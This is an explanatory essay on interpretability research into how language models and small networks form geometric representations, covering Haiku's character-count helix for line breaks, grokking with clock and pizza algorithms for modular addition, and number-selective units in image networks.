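Near the end of the network, Haiku represents the number of characters remaining in the line and the length of the likely next word in nearly perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can then separate words that fit from words that don't. With 8 characters remaining, the difference for "aluminum" is 8 − 9 = −1, so the line should break. For "tin" it is 8 − 4 = 4, so the word fits. Gurnee and colleagues built a classifier from this boundary and tested it on real text. It scored a randomly chosen token that should be a newline above a randomly chosen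 token that shouldn't 91% of the time.

The method is not optimal. An ideal predictor would add up the probabilities of all the words too long to fit on the line and move the total to the newline. Haiku appears to rely instead on the length of the most likely word.

### Reading, removing and editing the count

A linear probe can predict the character count from Haiku's activations after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985, but Gurnee and colleagues point out that the count need not lie on a straight line. They averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six directions captured 95% of the variance among the averages. In those six dimensions, the averages form a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three.

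They also broke the activations down into features, using a method related to the sparse autoencoder. Ten features responded to the character count, each over its own range, and the ranges widened as the count rose. In the worked example, two of the active features cover roughly 35 to 55 and 45 to 65 characters. The representation is therefore somewhat imprecise. When they fitted a separate probe for each count, the typical error after layer 1 was 5 characters, although later layers make the estimate more precise.

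To test whether Haiku uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the curve's directions from one early layer and compared the effect with deleting the same number of random directions. Deleting the curve's directions raised the loss substantially only when the next token was a newline, which a character count should help to predict.

They then edited the count in the worked example. For an activation a at a token with a count of 42, they calculated

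a′ = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

where μ_c is the average activation at count c. They made this change at the last two tokens in three early layers, and kept the two counts consistent with each other. Changing the activations within the six dimensions alone was enough to change whether the model broke the line. A similar edit to the number of characters remaining also worked.

Some of the counting heads normally attend from one newline to the previous one, but in git diffs, which record changes to code, they attend instead to the characters "@@". In a diff, the text to be counted can start after this marker. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the worked example without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it and the newline prediction failed. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and most of the disruptive ones were code symbols or delimiters. This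 suggests that the counting heads learned from text where such markers matter, including code.

### Why the curve ripples

A curve that bends through six dimensions can represent 150 counts with vectors of similar length, keeping neighbouring counts apart and leaving most of the network's dimensions free. On a straight line, if neighbouring counts must be one unit apart to be distinguishable, the vector for 150 has to be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Transformers repeatedly rescale their activations to a standard size, which makes such differences in length hard to use. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would avoid this problem but use up 150 dimensions.

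Fitting the counts into a few dimensions has a side effect, which is easiest to calculate for points on a loop. Suppose that each point should be similar to its very close neighbours and unrelated to all the others. With five dimensions, the best approximation keeps only a constant and the two slowest waves, since each wave needs a sine and a cosine. If the range of similar neighbours is very narrow, the waves have almost equal weights, and the similarity of two points separated by an angle θ is about

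(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ)/5

| Angle between points | 0° | 36° | 72° | 108° | 144° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended similarity | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Similarity in five dimensions | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.00 | −0.25 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The similarity falls below zero and then rises again. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern, which they call "ringing", in Haiku's representation of the count. Such a curve ripples when plotted in three dimensions. They also produced ringing in a simulation without text, in which 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere attracted their nearest neighbours and repelled the rest.

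The ripples are therefore weak evidence about why Haiku counts characters. Any ordered quantity might show them when a network represents it in a few dimensions. Karkada and colleagues derived similar ripples from how often words occur together, but their derivation needs a word for each value, and no token means "42 characters into the line". Haiku can represent the count on a curve only after computing it from the tokens.

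The curve's bending and its ringing probably have different explanations. Bending keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable, which should lower the loss. Ringing has no obvious benefit. It makes some distant counts look slightly alike, and the model has to suppress this interference when it turns attention scores into weights. The ringing seems to be a by-product of fitting a useful code into limited space.

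The heads that detect the margin require a single rotation that moves every count along the curve by the same amount. Curves made of sines and cosines allow this, but the curves in the simulation generally don't, so limited space alone doesn't explain it. Haiku's curve is close to one made of sines and cosines, which account for at most 10% less of the variance than the best possible set of the same number of directions. Training may have favoured sines and cosines because they can be rotated this way, but they could also have formed because the similarity between two counts depends mostly on how far apart they are.

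The widening ranges need a separate explanation, because plain waves would give every count a range of the same width. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line acts as a fixed reference point. Errors in the estimate probably also accumulate as the model adds up more tokens, which would make high counts less precise.

### The count during training

If training selected the count because it helps predict line breaks, the curve should become useful as it forms. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari followed a small transformer as it learned to predict line breaks in synthetic text of one fixed width. The curve emerged during an abrupt transition, as the network began to predict line breaks accurately. Deleting the directions that carry the count had no effect early in training. As the curve approached its final shape, deleting them raised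 the loss more and more and made the network less likely to predict a newline.

Chaudhari also found signs that training had escaped from a saddle, a point where the loss is nearly flat but curves downwards in some direction. A two-weight example shows how this can happen. Let a be the strength with which one part of a network writes the count, and b the strength with which another part reads it. Suppose the loss is

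L = ½(1 − ab)²

The slope for a is −b(1 − ab), so it depends on b, and the slope for b depends on a in the same way. When both weights are 0.01, each slope has a size of about 0.01. When both are 0.5, the size is 0.375. Computing a count helps only if another part of the network uses it, and that part is useful only if the count is there, so training is slow until both weights have begun to grow. This two-weight model is much simpler than a transformer, but it is consistent with Chaudhari's finding that smaller starting weights delayed the transition.

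The origin of the count is easier to interpret in the small network than in Haiku. The small network was trained only on line breaks, so no other task could have produced the count. But its problem was also easier, because with a single fixed width, a network can learn the count at which lines end and doesn't need to infer the width from earlier lines or compare it with the count.

### Open models

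Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for the same structure in models whose weights are public. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model's top prediction contained a newline where the line should break. For some models they also fitted linear probes for the character count:

| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best probe (R²) | Variance among averages in three directions |
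|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 63.9% to 75.1% across Gemma-3 models | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3% to 19.7% across four sizes | 0.363 | 78.8% |

The largest GPT-2 model predicted 19.7% of line breaks, while the much smaller Pythia-410m predicted 63.8%. Sinii and Balagansky think the difference depends more on training data and exposure to formatted text than on size. That would fit the idea that training selects for counting, since a model that rarely sees fixed-width text gains little from counting characters. But Sinii and Balagansky didn't vary the data, and the two model families also differ in architecture and tokenizer.

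The table also shows that a probe's accuracy can be a poor guide to whether a model uses the information the probe decodes. The probe did slightly better on Pythia-160m than on Pythia-410m, yet Pythia-160m predicted far fewer line breaks. The smaller model may count characters but be unable to combine the count with the line width and the next word.

The helix was very regular in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, less regular in Gemma-2-9B and irregular in GPT-2. In the three stronger models, it completed one turn about every 155 characters. This is close to the 150-character lines the researchers used, so the period may reflect the range of counts they analysed rather than a fixed unit in the models.

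*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B uses its helix. Deleting the three directions that carried most of the helix sharply increased the error in line break positions at every width tested, while deleting three random directions had little or no effect.

They then trained the model further in two ways. Training on line breaks lowered the average error from 13.5 characters to 4.6, but improved the fit to an ideal helix only from an R² of 0.69 to 0.73. Training the activations to match an ideal helix, with no loss term for the model's predictions, raised the fit to 0.93 but lowered the error only to 7.3. Before this further training, the errors were largest when the model had seen only one to three earlier line breaks, which suggests that its main difficulty was inferring the line width, not counting.

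When Todd and colleagues copied the improved helix from either retrained model into the original, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9. Training towards the helix must therefore have also changed other information that the later layers use. These results support the claim that the model needs the count, but they don't show that prediction training favours a perfect helix.

### Other things to count

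This machinery may help with more than line breaks. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, asked Llama 3.1 70B to write sentences of a given number of words. They found three attention heads in layer 18 whose combined response grew as the sentence approached its target length. The model also uses these heads when it has to infer the length. For example, after two random strings of equal length, it predicts a third of about the same length. It stores the length at the marks that end the strings. When Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the activations at those marks with ones from shorter strings, the model predicted that the third string would end sooner.

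The heads compare position with target length through matching curves, as Haiku's do for line breaks. Dunefsky and colleagues found signs that they also work in other kinds of text, including tweets in news articles and tables drawn with text characters. Training may therefore have selected a general way to track how much of something remains, rather than one specific to breaking lines. In wrapped text, Haiku's count is also useful for predicting the first word of the next line. If the maximum width is 50 characters and a line ends at 42, that word must have at least eight letters, because a shorter one would have fitted. Haiku has features that respond to how much space was left on the previous line.

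Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar curves in four other settings, using two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B. They studied how deeply a token is nested inside brackets, how far a line of Python code is indented, where a token lies in a table, and the magnitude of a number, which they defined as its power of ten. For each value they averaged the activations, then counted the directions needed to capture 90% of the variance among the averages:

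| Quantity | Best probe on new examples | Directions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Table column | 98% to 100% correct | 1 |
| Bracket depth | 53% to 57% correct | 1 |
| Indentation | 94% to 95% correct | 2 to 3, but 1 in some layers of Qwen3-4B |
| Table row | 75% to 82% correct | 1 to 4 |
| Magnitude | R² of 0.54 to 0.69 | 4 to 5 |

The averages for magnitude formed no clean curve and showed no clear order. In the Gemma models, none of the 20 features that varied most with magnitude rose or fell steadily with it. The test was too coarse to rule out a number line. It put 1,000 and 9,999 in the same group, and many four-digit numbers in web text are years, so the average for that group may mostly represent dates. The benefit to a model of tracking a number's power of ten is also less clear than the benefit of tracking how much of a line remains.

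The result for brackets is weaker than it looks. The probe was right more than 99% of the time on its training examples but only about half the time on new ones. In Gemma-2-2B, depth 0 had a distinct direction while depths 2 to 10 had nearly identical ones, so the one dominant direction may mainly distinguish tokens inside brackets from tokens outside them. The same opening bracket can occur at any depth, depending on the brackets before it, which contradicts Bassi and Tomar's explanation that the structure is simple because depth can be computed from the token itself.

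Bassi and Tomar also swapped the top three directions between tokens with different values. Probe accuracy fell by 26 to 83 percentage points on the tasks other than magnitude, while swapping random directions changed it by at most 1 point. They call this causal confirmation that the directions carry the information in a workshop abstract, but in the full paper they say they didn't test whether the model's own predictions depend on these directions. The evidence from these tasks therefore mostly shows that a probe can decode the information.

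### Training without fixed-width text

The evidence for selection is much stronger for line breaks. The count isn't written in the input, so the model has to compute it. Deleting the model's count harms the predictions that need it, editing it moves the line break, and in a small network its usefulness grew as the curve formed. Training probably also maintains the count in models still trained on fixed-width text, since removing it would raise the loss on newlines.

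None of these experiments removes the benefit of counting. Researchers could remove it by training two language models on the same documents, one with the original line breaks and one with each paragraph's line breaks moved to random places between words. The second model would see the same words and the same number of newlines, but the number of characters on a line would no longer predict where it ended. If the curve formed only in the first model, its usefulness for predicting fixed-width text would explain why it formed.

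If the curve formed in both, the model might be counting characters for tables, code or strings of equal length, and the researchers would have to disrupt those as well. Leaving newlines out of the loss would be a less complete test, because the space left on one line also helps to predict the first word of the next. The experiment could use a small model, since Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work that identified line breaking as a distinct skill in a Pythia model with 70 million weights.

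## When several solutions would work, which does training keep?

Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks by tracking its position along a curve, but other methods might work equally well, and nobody can list them all. For modular addition, however, researchers can write out several complete solutions and check which one a network has learned. The task is to predict (a + b) mod p, the remainder after dividing the sum by p. If p is 7, 3 + 5 gives 8, which leaves 1. The network receives each number as a separate token, so nothing in the input indicates that 4 comes after 3.

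### Grokking

A network can solve the training examples by memorising them. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. After about 1,400 epochs, or passes through the training pairs, it had memorised them. Its accuracy on the other 70% stayed low for thousands more epochs, then rose to nearly 100% around epoch 10,000. Researchers call this late jump from memorising to generalising "grokking".

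The jump is puzzling because a network that already answers every training pair correctly has little error left to reduce. But the training also included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The full loss is

L(total) = L(prediction) + ½α‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. Even when the prediction loss is close to zero, training can lower the total by finding smaller weights that give the same answers.

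### The clock

After the jump, the network adds by rotation, using the Clock method. It places each number n on a circle at an angle of wn, where w = 360° × k/p. The circle's frequency, k, is the whole number of times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 go round it. Frequencies k and p − k give mirror images of the same circle, so there are three different circles for p = 7 and 56 for p = 113.

To add a and b, the network combines their coordinates using two identities:

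cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

For 3 + 5 with p = 7 and k = 1, the angles are 154.3° and 257.1°. The identities give

(−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) = 0.62

(0.43)(−0.22) + (−0.90)(−0.97) = 0.78

The point (0.62, 0.78) lies at 51.4°, which is where the number 1 sits. The network then scores each possible answer c by cos w(a + b − c), which equals 1 for the right answer and less for all the others:

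| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| k = 3 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Total | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

On any one circle, two wrong answers score fairly close to the right one, and they get closer as p grows. Adding the scores from several circles separates the right answer from the wrong ones. With p = 113, for example, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35.

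The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used both of these frequencies, along with 41, 42 and 52. It also computed the products in the identities, which researchers couldn't find in GPT-J. For the cosine at frequency 14, its neurons supplied roughly 44.6 cos wa cos wb − 43.6 sin wa sin wb, close to the equal coefficients that the identity requires. Removing the five frequencies from the network's output made it worse than guessing, while removing all the others lowered its loss by 70%.

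Nanda and colleagues then measured two losses throughout training: the network's loss when it could use only the five frequencies, and its loss on the training pairs when it couldn't use them. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the loss with only those frequencies began to fall and the loss without them rose, so the clock was gradually replacing the memorised answers. Meanwhile, the ordinary training loss stayed flat but the squared weights shrank. This suggests that the clock grew because it needed smaller weights, not because it fit the training pairs better. Test accuracy jumped only afterwards, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks didn't grok.

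The embeddings also contained a sixth frequency that the later parts of the network hardly used. A probe might find it as easily as the other five.

### The pizza

The clock has to multiply, and attention makes this easier because it multiplies one quantity computed from the input by another. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers for p = 59 whose attention gave every token the same fixed weight. These networks still put the numbers on circles, but they averaged the two points instead of adding their angles.

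With p = 7 and k = 1, the midpoint for 3 + 5 is at 205.7° from the centre, and the one for 0 + 1 is at 25.7°. These directions are opposite, so both midpoints lie on a single line through the centre, as does the midpoint of every other pair whose sum leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. The lines for different answers divide the circle into slices, hence the name "pizza". The network can get the answer by doubling the midpoint's angle, since 25.7° and 205.7° both double to 51.4°. Its neurons can do this approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.

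The resulting score for an answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

The second factor is the clock's score. The first is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is small when the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. For the pairs whose sum leaves 1, it is:

| Pair | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 1.75 |
| 2 + 6 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 1.75 |
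| 3 + 5 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 1.75 |
| 4 + 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

Each circle is unreliable for some pairs, but another circle makes up for it. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time in a network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its outputs, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

Networks trained with mixtures of fixed and ordinary attention switched from pizza to clock as the share of ordinary attention rose, and wider networks needed a larger share before they switched. Which method a network learns depends on which operations its architecture makes easy. Accuracy can't explain the difference, because both methods answer every pair correctly.

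One pizza network had six circles in its embeddings. It reached 99.7% accuracy using just three of them, but 16.7% using just the other three. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the weaker circles formed early in training to cover pairs for which the main ones worked badly, then became less important as weight decay pruned the network. If so, the weaker circles are relics in the sense that Brunet and colleagues use in biology.

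Many networks didn't fit either description. Among one-layer transformers that solved the task, only 34% had clearly circular embeddings, and the share was 6% to 12% for networks with two to four layers. In some of the others, the embeddings lay along lines or more complicated curves.

### One algorithm or several?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of the same method. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which Fu and colleagues used to explain addition in base 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of numbers, and only one number is in every set.

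A prime such as 113 has no factors to use in this way, but a circle can still narrow down the answer. In the table of clock scores above, frequency 1 gives positive scores to 0, 1 and 2, while frequency 2 gives them to 1, 4 and 5. Only 1 is in both sets. McCracken and colleagues call sets like these approximate cosets. The members of each set are close together on a particular circle but needn't share a remainder.

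They prove that neurons following single-frequency waves select approximate cosets, and report that neurons follow such waves in clocks, pizzas and simpler networks without attention. This may also explain some of the networks without circular embeddings. Zhong and colleagues looked for nearly pure waves in the main directions of the embeddings, so their test could miss a network that mixed several frequencies in one direction. But the clock and the pizza compute their answers differently, so whether they count as one algorithm depends on how detailed the description is.

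The idea has been harder to extend to other operations. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) studied networks trained on other groups, including rearrangements of lists, and reported that the general method recurred but the features varied between runs. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues later examined networks trained on rearrangements under the same conditions and found circuits based on cosets instead.

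Multiplication also looked like an exception at first. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reported that networks trained on modular multiplication used all the frequencies about equally. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to analysing the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ onwards are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then they repeat. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying the numbers is therefore the same as adding their exponents. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, only a few frequencies stand out.

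The revised result strengthens the case that training selects these circles for the task. Networks trained on addition and multiplication arrange the numbers in different orders, each fitting its operation. If the circles came from the architecture or the tokens alone, the order should be the same for both. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a diffusion model, a type of image generator, also groks modular addition and uses periodic features when the numbers are given as images.

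### Circuit efficiency

The results so far don't explain why training would replace memorised answers that already work. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) propose that weight decay, which penalises large weights, eventually favours a general solution because it is more efficient. They call a circuit, or internal mechanism, efficient if it produces large differences between the scores of right and wrong answers using small weights.

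A memorising circuit must store more for every new training pair, while a general one doesn't change. Suppose, for simplicity, that memorising adds 1 unit to the weight penalty per pair and the clock adds 2,000 units in total. The clock then has the lower penalty once there are more than 2,000 pairs. Grokking also requires the general circuit to develop more slowly than the memorising one, since otherwise the network would generalise from the start.

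To test this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random answers, which could only be memorised, and others on enough correct examples that nearly all of their output came from the circles. The memorising networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew. The other networks didn't, although their efficiency varied a lot between random seeds.

The theory also predicts that grokking can be reversed, which Varma and colleagues call "ungrokking". They trained a network on all the pairs until it had generalised, then continued training on only some of them. If the smaller set was below a critical size, accuracy on the omitted pairs dropped sharply to nearly zero. As they had predicted, the critical size was the same for every strength of weight decay they tried. In the simplified example, changing α would multiply both weight-decay penalties equally and leave the crossing point at 2,000.

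This experiment removes a benefit of the clock late in training to test whether the network keeps it. The clock still gave the correct answer for every remaining pair, but it was no longer the most efficient way to do so. Correct answers alone were therefore not enough to maintain it. The experiment mainly measured test accuracy, though, so the decay of the circles themselves is inferred.

Near the critical size, the two kinds of circuit should be about equally efficient and might coexist. Varma and colleagues looked for this in 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs each. At least six runs settled at middling accuracy, a result their theory allowed but didn't require.

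They concede that the explanation is incomplete, because other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent may itself favour efficient circuits, as weight decay does. Efficiency also doesn't explain why the general solution uses waves, since other general solutions exist.

### Margins

In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) worked out what the solution with the largest margin looks like for modular addition. A network's margin is the gap between the scores of the right answer and the best wrong one, measured on the training pair where that gap is smallest. Earlier work had shown that as weight decay becomes very weak, the solution with the lowest total loss approaches the largest margin possible for weights of a given size.

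Their proof covers a network with one hidden layer, in which each neuron adds a value for a to a value for b and squares the sum. Squaring provides the products that the clock needs, because (x + y)² contains 2xy. If the layer has at least 4(p − 1) neurons and the training set includes every pair, each neuron in a maximum-margin solution uses a single frequency, and every frequency appears in some neuron.

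The clock scores for p = 7 show why every frequency appears. Suppose the network has a fixed total strength to divide among the circles. The average gap between the right answer's score and the wrong answers' scores is 1.17 however the network divides this strength, but the smallest gap depends on the division. It is 0.38 with one circle, 0.80 with two equal circles, and 1.17 with three equal circles, because every wrong answer then has the same score.

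Morwani and colleagues found the predicted single-frequency neurons in trained networks. In the network with squared neurons, the margin, which is how widely the network separates right answers from wrong ones with weights of a given size, approached the theoretical maximum. They also constructed a solution that fits all the data without using a small set of frequencies, and showed that it has a lower margin. These results support the idea that training selects for the largest possible margin. But the proof doesn't show that training must reach the solution with the largest margin, and it measures the size of the weights differently from ordinary weight decay.

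The transformers that Nanda and colleagues trained used only three to five of the 56 frequencies, which seems to contradict the theorem. McCracken and colleagues found that adding layers or trainable embeddings greatly reduces the number of frequencies. They also calculated how many are enough. If a network uses m frequencies drawn at random, then with probability at least ρ the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm, as long as

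m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For p = 113, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, six frequencies are enough, rising to eight for a modulus ten times as large. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. The calculation explains how a few frequencies can be enough, but not why deeper networks don't use the rest to widen the margin further.

There is also no full account of how the waves first arise, which *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) calls an open problem. The paper offers a theory for small networks with squared neurons, in which a new frequency appears each time training escapes from a saddle point. In its main example, the inputs already consist of three cosine waves, so the data determine which frequencies the network can learn.

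### Competition among frequencies

In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied which frequencies a network keeps, comparing the circles to species competing for limited resources. With p = 59 there are 29 possible circles, and the random starting embeddings contain all of them at roughly similar strengths. After training, usually only three to five remain.

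Circles that started stronger were more likely to survive. Across ten sets of starting embeddings, each with 50 training runs, the correlation between a frequency's initial strength and how often it survived was 0.85. To test whether initial strength affected survival, Ding and colleagues changed the strength of one frequency before training. It survived nearly every time when they made it much stronger than the others, and rarely when they made it much weaker. How fast a circle grew in the first few steps also helped predict its survival.

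The network also kept more circles when its embeddings had more dimensions, and fewer when weight decay was stronger. Without weight decay, it kept every frequency and failed to generalise, so having circles is not enough for a network to add correctly.

The comparison with ecology was less successful as mathematics. Ecologists often model competing species with the Lotka-Volterra equations, in which the effect of one species on another depends on the product of their populations. When Ding and colleagues fitted equations of this kind to the strengths of the circles, they had too many adjustable terms and became unstable. A simpler equation worked well:

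dx/dt = Ax + b

Here x lists the strengths of all the circles, and A and b are constants fitted to each training run. Some circles helped each other grow and others held each other back. Because the constants come from the run itself, the fit describes these interactions but doesn't explain why they occur.

"Fittest" is also a misleading word for the surviving circles because, when p is prime, no single frequency is better at addition than any other. If we double every number modulo 7, for instance, 3 + 5 = 1 becomes 6 + 3 = 2, which is still correct, and the circle of frequency 1 becomes the circle of frequency 2. Frequency is like the colour of the balls in Sober's toy. Nanda's network shows selection of frequency 14, but if Ding and colleagues are right, the selection was for a strong start, which frequency 14 happened to have.

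### Chance and history

Nanda and colleagues report the frequencies for five runs that differed only in their random seed. All five networks used the same algorithm, but with different frequencies:

| Run | Frequencies |
|---|---|
| Main | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

Three frequencies (31, 42 and 52) appear in two runs each. If each run had drawn its frequencies at random from the 56 available, we would expect 2.8 such repeats. So the runs all use waves, but their choice of frequencies looks random. Some sets may still be better than others, because each frequency gives some wrong answers almost the same score as the right one, and the other frequencies in the set have to rule those answers out. Varma and colleagues suggest that this could be why efficiency varied so much between seeds.

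Selection and chance may have played similar roles in evolution. Organisms build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, although a mirror-image chemistry would presumably work equally well. Selection could have favoured using one form consistently, while chance determined which one. Similarly, training would favour circles, while the starting weights would determine their frequencies.

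But an accident in training is much easier to study than one in evolution. Evolution on Earth happened once, while researchers can repeat a training run and change a single frequency in the starting weights. They can then show that this difference caused the outcome, which biologists can seldom do for events in the distant past.

The circles also depend on each other more than competing species usually do. When Ding and colleagues removed all but one circle from a trained network, the network could no longer add. It needed three circles to bring the loss close to zero. Whether a frequency survives therefore depends partly on which others are present.

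The comparison with extinction fails as well. In an experiment that removed every frequency but the strongest from the starting embeddings, training brought back some of the missing ones and ended with four circles. In the standard Lotka-Volterra equations, a species with a population of zero stays at zero, because each term in its growth is multiplied by its population. Gradient descent can recreate a missing frequency without a mutation if doing so lowers the loss.

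### Beyond modular addition

Modular addition gives the clearest evidence that training can select for periodic structure. Prieto and colleagues found that the circles form even when no pair of numbers is more common than any other. But these networks are trained only on addition, where the structure is useful, so the result doesn't show that predicting text would reward the same structure.

Weight decay also favours solutions with smaller weights, regardless of accuracy. In these networks the clock replaced answers that were already correct, so training selected it for producing correct answers with smaller weights. Language models, however, never predict their training text perfectly, so they always have some error left to reduce. Varma and colleagues expect efficiency to matter there too, but they don't expect the same clean contest between memorising and generalising, because many circuits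 develop at different speeds and contribute to different predictions.

Modular addition also doesn't explain why language models from different developers share the periods 2, 5 and 10. For p = 113, the random starting weights seem to determine which frequencies a network uses. If the same were true of language models, their periods would differ.

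## Why do image networks show a number sense, even before training?

Before training, a network that will learn modular addition contains weak versions of all the circles it might later keep. Some image networks start with something closer to a finished structure. Even with random weights, some of their units respond most to a particular number of dots, and a simple classifier can use the network's activations to tell which of two pictures has more dots. Psychologists call this rough judgement of how many things there are a number sense, and they find it in people and many other animals. Training on ordinary photographs still changes the number sense in these networks.

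### From reconstructed images to random weights

In 2012 Stoianov and Zorzi trained a network to reconstruct 51,200 unlabeled black-and-white images containing up to 32 objects. *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains* reports that after training, some hidden units responded more strongly the more objects an image contained, while others responded to size. *An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense* (Zorzi and Testolin, 2018) describes such training as learning by observation, because the network only builds an internal model of its input.

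According to *Once upon a time there was complex numerical estimation*, a commentary on the study, the images measured 30 × 30 pixels and contained separate rectangles. The number of rectangles was therefore one of the main ways the images differed, and a network that represented it could probably reconstruct them better.

In 2019, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder trained a network to recognise objects in photographs and showed it images of dots only after training. Zhang and Wu describe the test in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020). It used 16 numbers from 1 to 30 and three sets of images. One set had dots of random size and spacing, another kept their total area and density constant, and the third used various shapes spread over an equal area. Each combination of number and set had seven images, for a total of 336.

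A unit counted as number-selective if its response differed significantly between numbers (p < 0.01) but not between image sets, and if the effect of number didn't differ significantly between the sets. Of the 37,632 units in the last convolutional layer, 3,601 (9.6%) met these criteria. Each responded most strongly to one number and less to numbers further from it, much as number neurons recorded from monkeys do.

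In 2020 Zhang and Wu found number-selective units in an untrained network and concluded that the test for them was faulty. But when Kim and colleagues reported such units in AlexNet with random weights in 2021, many researchers concluded that a visual number sense needs no learning.

### The sampling criticism

Zhang and Wu gave Nasr's network random weights and showed it the original 336 images. In this untrained network, 12.8% of the units passed the test for number selectivity, more than in the trained network. When they repeated the test with 20 images per combination, the share in the trained network fell to about 2%, and with 80 it fell to zero. The share in the untrained network also fell rapidly. They argue that 336 images are far too few to test 37,632 units, and that the number-selective units were an artefact of the small sample.

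This explanation of the results isn't quite right, because the number of units doesn't affect the chance that any one of them passes. If the units' responses depended on neither number nor image set, about 1% would pass by chance (0.01 × 0.99 × 0.99), or about 370 units, however many images the researchers used. Chance therefore can't explain most of the 3,601 units that passed.

The share falls because the test treats a failure to detect differences between image sets as evidence that there are none. Suppose a unit's average response differs between two sets by 0.15 standard deviations. With seven images per combination, each set has 112 images and the difference is only 1.1 standard errors, so the unit passes. With 80 images per combination, each set has 1,280 images and the same difference is 3.8 standard errors, above the threshold of about 2.6, so the unit fails even though its response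 to number hasn't changed.

The larger samples therefore show that the units respond to a mixture of number and appearance. When Zhang and Wu trained a network of the same design to report the number of dots, 68.4% of its units passed the stricter test, and about 60% still passed with 100 images per combination. Even this network hadn't learned a fully abstract concept of number. Its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 64.2% when the dots varied 50% more in size than in training, although it remained accurate for up to four dots.

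The untrained baseline is stronger evidence than the sampling problem against the claim that training produces the number sense. Two later studies also found that training on photographs makes number-selective units rarer. Nasr and Nieder (2021), in *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, tested the same design with zero to four dots and found that 16.9% of units were number-selective before training and 10.5% after. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, found that the share fell from 7.7% to 5.7% in AlexNet.

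But these shares don't measure how reliable the units are. In Nasr and Nieder's untrained network, the average responses of number-selective units had a standard error of 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.043 after training. The trained network had fewer number-selective units, but their responses were much more consistent.

### How random weights produce a tuned unit

A picture with more dots has more edges and bright pixels, so some units with random weights respond more as the number of dots rises, and others respond less. According to *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Nasr's and Kim's groups both showed that a weighted sum of these two kinds of response can produce a unit that responds most to an intermediate number of dots.

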